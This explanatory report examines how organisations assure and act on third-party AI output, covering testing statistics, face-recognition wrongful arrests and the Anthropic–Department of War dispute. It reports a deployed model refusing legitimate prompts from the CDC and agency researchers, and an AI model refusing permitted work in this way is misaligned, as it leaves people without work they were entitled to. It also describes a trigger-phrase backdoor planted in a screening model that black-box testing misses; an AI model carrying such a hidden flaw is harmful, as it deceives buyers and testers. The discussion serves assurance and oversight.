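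Powell and Oswald worked through only hypothetical cases, and their main recommendation is that agencies try the framework on real ones. The framework's entry in the British government's catalogue of assurance techniques, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, lists two limitations: using the framework takes considerable capacity and a wide range of expertise, and suppliers may withhold information. A further weakness is that most interviewees did not regard independent oversight bodies as integral to assurance. If an agency fills in and approves its own card, it has a record of its reasons, but nobody outside the agency has tested them.

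### Hiring somebody else to check

A buyer that lacks the skills to assess a model can hire a company to do it. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that the market contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. They conducted 15 interviews with officials and companies to find out how much of this activity reaches the security sector.

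Interviews revealed large differences between intelligence agencies, the armed forces and police forces. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly anybody to hire, so they built their own methods and still use outside tools only for specialised tasks. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has released one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use. Bailo stores model cards and requires a technical review and a policy review of each. The armed forces have "pockets of excellence" but too few experts, and several interviewees said outside help was critical. Police forces are mostly at an early stage and have no common standard.

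The police have done what the judges in *Bridges* asked for. For the wider introduction of live face recognition, they commissioned independent tests of accuracy and bias from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, which hired a private company. This shows that a force without specialists can learn about the accuracy and bias of software it cannot inspect. The arrangement also puts two more organisations between the force and the measurements, so the force has to ask for the detailed results and test conditions as well as the overall conclusion.

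Secrecy makes outside help harder to hire. Karner and colleagues report that police forces can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they turn to the same few companies that have already passed security checks, and worry about depending on them. Buyers are also confused about what assurance services offer. Some of the companies selling assurance also develop AI, so a buyer has reason to ask whose products they have checked.

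Karner and colleagues recommend certifying assurance providers, among other measures. *One year on*, from the British technology trade association techUK, describes a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, which aims to bring reliable assurance tools to market faster. But even certified assessors with good tools need information about the model. Karner and colleagues list unequal access to information among the things holding the assurance market back, so a hired expert may have no better access than the buyer.

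### What a clean test proves

An outside tester can feed the system examples and count its errors. Suppose a supplier claims that its detector flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless files, and a hospital tries 1,000 harmless files and the detector flags none. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a detector that flagged one harmless file in 1,000, ten times the claimed maximum, would still have a 37% chance of flagging none in such a test.

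To see how many files the hospital needs, let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still standing is therefore the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

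*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a hospital runs *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Bringing that bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Testing a detector for false alarms is quite practical. A hospital that scans a million files a month scans 30,000 in about a day, and its analysts need to check only the files that the detector flags.

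Missed attacks are harder to measure. If 100 malicious files arrive each month, the hospital would need 25 years to collect 30,000 of them, and it would have to recognise the ones that the detector missed. A miss rate low enough to require that many files is also far below what detectors achieve. Anderson and Roth's model missed about 7% of malicious files at its stricter setting. If the hospital tested such a model on one month's 100 malicious files and counted seven misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

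The hospital could instead test the model on malicious files from a public collection. But the supplier may have trained the model on the same collection, in which case the test partly measures how well the model remembers those files. Only someone who knows what is in the training data can rule this out, so the supplier's secrecy about its data can undermine even a test that doesn't examine the model's internals.

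The trials also have to be independent. Scanning one invoice program 30,000 times reveals almost nothing about other programs. With faces, errors may cluster on a few people, like the two "lambs" in South Wales. If the test watchlist happens to contain no such faces, the software will look better than it is. A result for the public as a whole also doesn't carry over to each group within it. To show a false match rate below one in 10,000 for each of eight groups, a tester needs about 30,000 trials per group without a false match, or 240,000 in total.

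An error rate also means less when somebody is trying to cause the error. Suppose the detector misses one in 10,000 versions of a malicious program. That's excellent if attackers choose a version at random, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can keep altering the program until one version passes, then send that version to every hospital he can find.

### When a test result expires

The 3/*n* bound applies to the model version and the kind of files that the hospital tested. If either changes, the bound may no longer hold.

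A model's error rate can change in a new setting even if the model stays the same. Suppose the detector flags one in 200 harmless programs from small software firms and one in 20,000 other harmless files. In the supplier's test, small firms' programs make up 1% of the files, and the overall false alarm rate is about one in 10,000. At the hospital, which buys from many local firms, such programs make up 20% of the files, and the false alarm rate is about one in 1,000. That is ten times as high, although the supplier reported its result truthfully. For face recognition, a different camera angle, poorer light or a longer watchlist could have a similar effect.

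This is why Powell and Oswald expect most agencies to run their own performance tests in addition to the supplier's. They also want results for each relevant group and an explanation of why the tester chose those groups. In the example, the supplier could have warned the hospital by reporting results for small firms separately.

A buyer may find it hard to notice when a supplier changes the model. NEC's manager said that a new version of its algorithm typically comes out once a year, so a force that tested one version would have known when to test again if NEC told it about the release. But many suppliers run the model on their own computers and can replace it overnight. Cobbe and colleagues found that large providers often reserve the right to do so. The new model may be better on average and still make errors on files that the old one handled correctly, so thirty thousand error-free trials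 of the old version don't rule out such errors.

The hospital can at least tell when something has changed. It can keep a few hundred files, run them through the detector every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. With a detector as consistent as EMBER's model, a single different score would reveal an update (or a change in how the software prepares the files). A language model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so the hospital would have to repeat each question many times and look for a shift in the pattern of answers. Matching results don't prove that there was no update, because a new version may differ only on files outside the sample.

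Banning updates would make the detector gradually miss more malware, because attackers keep writing new kinds. A better contract would require the supplier to attach a version number to each score, give notice of changes and let the hospital run the new version silently beside the old one for a day. A day's mail is enough to repeat the test for false alarms but not to check for missed attacks. For those, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's tests or on an outside laboratory with a large stock of recent malware. Urgent updates may have to go in before anybody has tested them, but the hospital can run its test afterwards and keep the old version ready.

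### What a tester cannot see from outside

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss important things. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the paper's reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge what caused an output because they don't know how the developer designed the model.

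Suppose the hospital uses a language model to screen its email, and somebody has tampered with the training data so that the model passes any message containing a certain odd phrase. A tester could send 30,000 malicious emails without ever using the phrase, and the model would appear sound because its average error rate really would be low. Somebody with access to the training data might find the planted examples.

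Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access, which earlier researchers proposed. Applied to the model that reads email, they would allow a tester to do roughly the following:

| Level | What the tester gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, with basic documentation | The share of malicious test emails that the model passes |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities behind the answers, the chance to train the model further, and the developer's own test results | How close the model came to blocking an email it passed, and which weaknesses the developer already knows about |
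| White-box | Also the model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal findings | Whether the test emails were in the training data, and whether anybody planted examples there |

A buyer needs only black-box access to count false alarms. Even white-box access wouldn't give the buyer a short reason for each verdict, just as it doesn't for EMBER's model.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to a model. An outsider who can copy the weights can steal the product and could remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when testers can read a model's internals. They rate it as medium when testers can only send prompts, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. Access that lets a tester alter the model is the most dangerous kind, because the tester could plant a hidden flaw.

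Hurel and colleagues propose ways to reduce these risks without shutting testers out. A tester could examine the weights in a secure environment that prevents copying, using a login that expires automatically. The developer would screen the tester's staff and log their sessions, and the contract would set rules for destroying data and reporting leaks. Contracts could also protect testers who act in good faith from legal action. Hurel and colleagues also call for common terms and standards, because there is currently no agreed minimum level of access. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, commit to giving external evaluators "sufficient access", but researchers disagree about what that means in practice.

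These proposals come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies. Google, which develops such models, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe their risk ratings as indicative. They consider only private evaluators' testing of closed, general-purpose frontier models, so a specialised malware detector falls outside their scope, though many of the same safeguards would suit one. They also leave out access by regulators, who may need to examine a system against its developer's wishes.

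A hospital is unlikely to get white-box access to a model or have the expertise to use it, but it could ask the supplier for an independent tester's report. The report should state which version was tested, what level of access the tester had and who paid for the work. If the version is missing, the hospital can't tell whether the findings apply to the model it is about to install. The hospital also needs to know the level of access, because a tester who "found no hidden flaws" may have had no way to look for them.

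## What is lost when one organisation acts on another's AI output?

Many organisations act on the output of a model that they neither bought nor chose, because another police force, a partner agency or a head office has passed it on. Unlike a buyer, they have no chance to question the supplier before a contract is signed. They usually receive a conclusion without the details that would show how far to trust it.

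### From 0.87 to "security concerns"

Suppose the hospital belongs to a regional network whose members warn each other about dangerous senders. The contractor's program has scored 0.87, and the warning loses something at each step:

1. The score. The network's shared list has room for only two verdicts, "malicious" and "clean", so the 0.87 disappears.
2. The threshold. A second hospital runs the same detector with a threshold of 0.90 and would have let the program through. It imports the list automatically, and so adopts its neighbour's threshold without anybody there deciding to.
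3. The caveat. The first hospital's analyst noted that nobody had yet run the program to see what it did. The second hospital's purchasing software has no field for notes.
4. The fact that a model was involved. A purchasing officer turns down the contractor's bid and gives "security concerns" as the reason.

Nobody in this chain has lied. Each person left out something that the next one had no obvious use for, and a purchasing officer can't do much with a decimal score. But if the contractor appeals, the second hospital can tell him only that the warning came from the first, and it may not know that there is a score to ask for.

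Caveats were lost in this way long before AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Butler found that several key judgements before the war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

### What senior officials trusted

Hughes and colleagues work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which helps write assessments for ministers, asked them how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence" (findings that rest wholly or partly on AI). Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials discussed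 what to do about the output of a fictitious but technically plausible model.

The officials questioned this material much harder than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted a model more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its output a good reason to investigate, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. Before taking such action, they wanted corroboration from sources a person could interpret, such as open-source material or secret reports.

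Only a minority asked for technical details, such as the model's past performance or training. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. A minister with an hour to decide might ask fewer questions. The officials also knew from the start that the intelligence came from AI. In real life, they can be this sceptical only if someone tells them that AI was used.

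### When to mention the model

Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a finished assessment seldom needs more detail about AI than the fact that analysts used it. The analyst who writes the assessment is responsible for checking the model's error rates and allowing for them in her conclusions. Some uses are so minor that mentioning them would clutter the assessment, and one official warned that details about a tool might lead readers to give the tool too much weight.

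An assessment may depend so heavily on a model's output that the conclusion would be invalid if the model were wrong. Readers of such an assessment need to know about the model and its weaknesses.

Even then, little of the detail would reach a minister. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts start with several technical measures, including error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. The analysts would reduce these to a rating for the model's accuracy and another for its consistency over time, then combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence the standard phrases British analysts already use for probability and confidence.

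A combined rating keeps assessments readable, but it discards information that could affect a decision. One model might earn a middling rating because it tests very well but is only a month old, and another because it has been mediocre for five years. An official could reasonably ask for more tests of the first and discount the second, but she can't tell them apart from the combined rating alone. Hughes and colleagues would offer technical annexes and short expert briefings to anyone who wants more detail, which helps readers who know enough to ask.

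They also recommended that the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for British analysts, write guidance on when and in what terms to disclose the use of AI. The CIA has since faced similar questions. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-based findings. He asked, among other things, how much confidence such findings deserve and how analysts should distinguish them from human judgement.

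### Two reports from one model

Failing to mention the model can do harm even when everyone has stated their own confidence honestly. Suppose 1% of the people on a list are planning an attack, so the odds that a given person is a plotter are 1 to 99. Two agencies each report that a particular man is suspicious. Each report, taken alone, multiplies the odds by 10, because it is ten times as likely to be made about a plotter as about anyone else.

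If the two agencies reached their conclusions independently, an analyst can multiply by both:

(1/99) × 10 × 10 = 100/99

Odds of 100 to 99 are a probability of 100/199, or about 50%. If both agencies merely passed on the output of the same model about the same data, the second report adds nothing:

(1/99) × 10 = 10/99

The probability that the man is a plotter is 10/109, or about 9%. An analyst who multiplies twice puts it at about 50%.

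Counting people makes it easier to see why. Take a list of 10,000 people, 100 of them plotters, and a model that flags 90% of plotters and 9% of everybody else. It flags 90 plotters and 891 others. The value of a second report depends on how many of those 891 it would clear:

| Source of the second report | Plotters flagged twice | Others flagged twice | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
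| An equally accurate, independent source | 81 | 80 | 50% |
| A different model trained on similar data | 86 | 446 | 16% |
| The same model | 90 | 891 | 9% |

The middle row assumes the second model flags 95% of the plotters the first model flagged and half of those it missed. Two models from different suppliers can come close to this if they were trained on the same examples. Quite different models can also make the same error if both receive the same mistranslated phone call.

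The error from counting copies as independent reports grows with the number of copies. Three independent reports would raise the probability to 91%, while three copies of the same output would leave it at 9%. Hughes and colleagues also describe cases where one model's output becomes another's input, or where a biased model steers the collection of new data. The new data then contains more of what the model was biased towards finding, and the model's confidence rises.

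The officials in the exercise were right to ask for corroboration from sources other than AI. But the person who combines the reports can provide it only if she knows where each one came from, and she can't tell from a bare statement that "AI was used" whether two reports share a model. She needs each model's name and version, and the data it processed. An agency could supply these under a code name without revealing how the model works.

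Hughes and colleagues cite corroborating sources as an example of a use that may be too peripheral to mention. That seems the wrong example, because if a model "confirms" a report by comparing it with material the same model produced, the same evidence is counted twice.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, a gun-detection system's output and a human correction reached the same people, but the correction went unnoticed. The county's schools introduced the system, from Omnilert, in 2023. It searches images from their existing cameras for objects that look like guns.

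On the evening of Monday, 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. Griffin (2025) reports that he had been eating crisps and had put the empty bag in his pocket. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official times, and The Baltimore Banner adds details from an investigation by the state's inspector general for education:

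| Time | Who | What they had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software | Camera images of Allen's hand | Sent an alert to five school employees and ten people in the police department |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison | The alert | Cancelled it |
| By 7:17 | The principal | A text message with a link to the video | Enlarged the picture, missed the cancellation and rang the school's police officer |
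| After the call | The school's police officer | The principal's account | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

Allen says in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They found the crisp bag.

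Three reviewers correctly rejected the alert within about two minutes. But they sent the cancellation as a separate text, which the principal overlooked while examining the picture on a phone. The patrol officers then received a report of a person with a weapon that didn't mention the model's doubtful guess or the reviewers' verdict. This happened even though a member of the officers' own department had helped cancel the alert and ten people there had received it.

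Afterwards, each party explained its own part in the incident. School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended and that the principal hadn't known about the cancellation. Under the district's procedure, principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes" and should take any concerns to the central security office. The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The police promised, in a joint statement with the school system, to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure.

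A company spokesperson blamed the alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but the inspector general wrote that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. The district needs to know which is right because better lighting might prevent the first kind of error, while the second could happen to anybody who holds a phone at hip height.

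The inspector general also reported that the system had shown no bias, arguing from its design that it looks for objects and doesn't consider race. As with the cameras in South Wales, somebody would have to compare error rates between groups to find out whether it is biased. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that no test of the software could settle.

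The district retrained its administrators in November. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the principals had received the original training, because nobody had produced attendance records. Reminders may help, but a principal who sees what looks like an armed teenager and can't reach the security office will probably still call the police. Two of the inspector general's other recommendations address the problem more directly. One is to reconsider how many people receive alerts, and the other is to make staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same thing. The app could then mark the picture itself as cancelled. The alert might also include the fact that fewer than 1% of past alerts required a call to the police.

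### How a possible match became a "hit"

Hughes and colleagues left out intelligence used to support warrant applications. American police have used face recognition this way for years, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how caveats about a match can be lost before the application reaches a magistrate.

In October 2018, somebody stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The city's police sent a dark, blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, who ran it through their face recognition software. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software returned hundreds of photos and that a state examiner picked out Williams's, citing features such as the shape of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair. The account of what happened next comes from his lawyers' allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which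 remain one side's account because the case was settled.

| Document or step | What it contained | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| State police report to Detroit, March 2019 | Williams's name, an expired licence photo and a warning in capitals that this was not a positive identification | The score and the other candidates |
| Photo line-up, July 2019 | Williams's current licence photo and five others | Any real eyewitness: the woman who chose him worked in security for the shop and had only watched the video |
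| Request for an arrest warrant, July 2019 | A face recognition "hit" and an identification from a line-up | The warning, the poor quality of the still and the fact that the witness had not been there |

The state's database also held a more recent licence photo of Williams. The software had not returned it as a likely match, which was evidence against the match it did return. The detective knew the matching photo was out of date, because he used the newer one in the line-up, but he didn't mention this in his request. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. In January 2020, police arrested Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

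This was another case of double counting. The magistrate appeared to have two independent pieces of evidence, but both came from the same video, and the witness already knew about the software's match.

A real eyewitness would have been better, but her identification would still have been weaker evidence than usual, because face recognition selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 80% of the time and an innocent man 10% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. If the innocent man is a lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that police who put the software's candidate in a line-up may in effect trick the witness into choosing him.

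The organisations involved placed the failure at different points. The state police said they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "sloppy". According to a statement in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the department had only general policies at the time of the arrest and later wrote a policy requiring three sign-offs. Williams's lawyers allege that some face recognition rules already existed when the detective took over the case and that he ignored them.

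### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and accepted new rules, which his lawyers describe in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). Several of them restore what had dropped out in his case:

- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a face recognition lead alone, or seek a warrant with only a lead and a line-up. A detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign.
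- Whoever requests or runs a search must record the quality of the picture, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database without coming up as a match.
- Witnesses may not learn that the software picked anybody, and must state how confident they are.
- If prosecutors charge anybody in a case that involved a search, the police must give them these records.
- The police must review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get a warrant, and tell the prosecutor where they had no other evidence.

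A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. These rules are unusually strict, but they bind only one city's police. They also require the police to send the records to the prosecutor, and the defence may then obtain them from the prosecutor. That may be too late for some defendants. In White's *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, a lawyer for Williams points out that people charged after a face recognition search and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record.

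### "Has been identified"

The Post's investigation suggests that Detroit's former practices were common. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own rules. One officer described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

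Fifteen of the 23 departments did this at least once, but that count doesn't measure what share of arrests were unsupported. Departments willing to release detailed records may also be more careful than the rest, or better at keeping files.

The Post counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a search. ACLU of Georgia has since published a list of more than a dozen. In one of the eight cases, a bank in Miami gave police footage of the wrong customer, Jason Vernau, who had cashed a genuine cheque on the same day as a fraud. The software correctly identified him, but police never checked the time of the transaction, and he spent three days in jail. A more accurate model would not have helped him, because the bank had supplied the wrong footage.

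After an attack on a security guard near St. Louis, a detective used facial recognition to compare a blurry still of a man in a hood and surgical mask with a database of mugshots. Officers then guided the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered little, towards Christopher Gatlin's photo. They left the search out of their complaint, writing only that Gatlin "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

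His public defender learned of the search from the police report. Months after the arrest, an officer testified that he had filmed the photo line-up. Only then did the prosecutor request the video, although the police report had mentioned it. A judge watched it in February 2024 and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

### A search in West Fargo, an arrest in Tennessee

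The best-documented case to come to light in 2026 is that of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of using a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. She said she had never been there. MPR News' *Fargo-Moorhead News* (2026) reports that the lead came from another city, West Fargo, where police investigating a similar case ran the photos on suspects' fake IDs through their own face recognition software.

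That software came from Clearview AI, which has billions of photos, many of them from the internet. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), West Fargo's police chief said it had found a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, and that his department had passed this "intelligence information" to Fargo. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media accounts. He wrote in court documents that she appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land, which also reports that nobody from his department contacted her before the arrest.

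The detective's comparison was weak corroboration, because the software had already selected Lipps for her resemblance to a suspect and a human was likely to notice the same resemblance. These accounts of the investigation include no evidence that she was in North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said afterwards that his department "would not have allowed" the use of the technology. But his officers could act on West Fargo's results without using it themselves. A department that restricts a tool also has to decide what to do with leads that other departments obtained with it, because otherwise its officers can still act on searches that its own rule would forbid.

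Zibolski first maintained that his officers had used the right safeguards, but admitted mistakes about a week later. MPR News reported that he apologised, while Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the police had acknowledged "a few errors" without apologising directly.

### What reached the courts

In all three cases, courts or lawyers could see that police had used face recognition. Williams's magistrate read about a "hit", and Gatlin's lawyer found the search in a police report. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* cites charging documents, supplied by Lipps's lawyer, that attribute her identification to the software. In Williams's case, at least, the court lacked the information that would have cast doubt on the match.

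These cases are probably not typical, because people are more likely to discover a bad search if somebody recorded it. The Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure, and that police and prosecutors rarely tell the public when they have used face recognition. Biometric Update, citing the newspaper's earlier reporting, adds that officers often chose wording meant to obscure its use. A defendant whose file says only that she "has been identified" has no reason to ask for a score. If she then pleads guilty, her case may never appear on a list of wrongful arrests. A review like Detroit's could still find it, but only if the police can tell from their own files that somebody ran a search.

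## Who can see how a model is used, its supplier or its customer?

To reconstruct a search or a verdict, a reviewer needs the prompt (whatever someone sent to the model), the output and the log. Who has these records depends largely on whose computers run the model.

Suppose the hospital now uses a language model to read its email. It can send each email to the supplier's servers, or it can run a copy of the model in its own cloud account under a contract that gives the supplier no data. An intelligence agency can put a copy on a classified network with no connection to the supplier.

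| | Supplier's servers | Customer's own cloud, no data returned | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds prompts, outputs and logs | Supplier; the customer has whatever copies it keeps | Customer, on a cloud company's machines | Agency |
| Who can detect misuse | Supplier and customer | Customer | Agency, and any overseer it has to admit |
| Who can detect failure | Supplier sees refusals and outages; customer sees wrong answers | Customer, which may tell the supplier | Agency, which may tell the supplier |
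| Who can switch the model off | Supplier or customer, at once | Customer; the cloud company could suspend the account | Agency |

Contracts can change some of these entries. If a contract requires the supplier to delete prompts after 30 days, a reviewer who looks for them later will not find them.

A supplier that hosts its model can step in when it sees misuse. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's main model, has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. This version can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange more suitable access.

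A supplier that hosts the model also sees activity from many customers at once. If an attacker sends the same phishing email to 50 hospitals, the supplier may notice the pattern, whereas hospitals that run their own copies of the model would each see one odd message. But the supplier doesn't learn what each hospital does with the model's verdict on the email.

If a hospital runs a model in its own cloud, it gains privacy, but only the hospital can then notice an employee using the model to look up a neighbour's test results.

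The US military's use of Claude resembles the case in the classified-network column. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. A safeguard records risk scores for prompts but can't interrupt the model. Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores, so only the department can use the scores to detect misuse by its own people. Anthropic also can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. It can only supply a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. This account comes from Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute it.

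A supplier's staff working at a customer's site can sometimes see usage that isn't reported to the supplier over the network. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a claim that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers worked inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic surveillance for the United States. But engineers with security clearances probably can't tell their employer everything they see there.

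### What a usage policy can do when nobody is watching

Claude Gov's usage policy, which listed what customers agreed not to do, was looser than the commercial policy. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used the model.

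Such a policy still has some effect. Before signing, the customer has to say which limits it won't accept, and this is how the public learned that the department wanted no limits beyond the law. After signing, the customer's own lawyers and inspectors have a written rule to apply. An inspector who can read the risk scores could check the department's conduct against Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic can't do itself.

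If the supplier learns of a breach, it can end the contract. A customer on a classified network would keep the copy it already has but wouldn't get the next model. This threat is weak if the supplier is unlikely to find out. If losing the supplier would cost an agency $200 million and one breach in 1,000 comes to light, the threat deters about as much as a guaranteed fine of $200,000.

A supplier can also learn of a questionable use by chance. According to Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use. A supplier that depends on such conversations can't claim to be monitoring compliance with its policy.

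The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain tasks, and this training applies on any network. But the model has only the information its user provides. An analyst who asks it to match two lists of phone locations needn't mention that the phones belong to Americans.

### How two clauses led to two lawsuits

The main dates in the dispute come from Lin's order, the parties' own statements and the later appeal ruling:

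| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. |
| 24 February 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he may label it a supply chain risk, or invoke a law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. |
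| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reaches its own agreement with the department. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws. |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her. |
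| 27 August | Lin rules against the government on one designation and on the wider ban. |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation. |

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

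The government objected that a private company was claiming a veto over military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. In Amodei's next statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he denied wanting any part in operational decisions.

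Each side had a reasonable point. An elected government answers to courts and voters in a way that a software company doesn't. But "all lawful uses" limits the department only if someone outside it can find out how it uses the model, which Anthropic couldn't do.

In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that a future version might be delivered with hidden flaws. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware.

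This worry is technically sound, because a tester who sees only a model's answers can easily miss a planted flaw. But it applies to every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier than any other "black box". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She also held that the law used for the designation she reviewed covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

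The appeals court applied a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", hostile or not. For the majority, it was enough that Claude's training could constrain the department's operations. They attributed the exclusion to Anthropic refusing a contract term, not to the company's public statements.

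According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms. If that operation was the one Michael complained about, the two courts interpreted it very differently, because Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had not objected. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

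Under the majority's reading, the department can now treat a refusal built into a model as a reason to exclude its supplier. Such a refusal is the only limit a supplier can impose on a network it can't see. Suppliers other than Anthropic may leave it out if they want military contracts.

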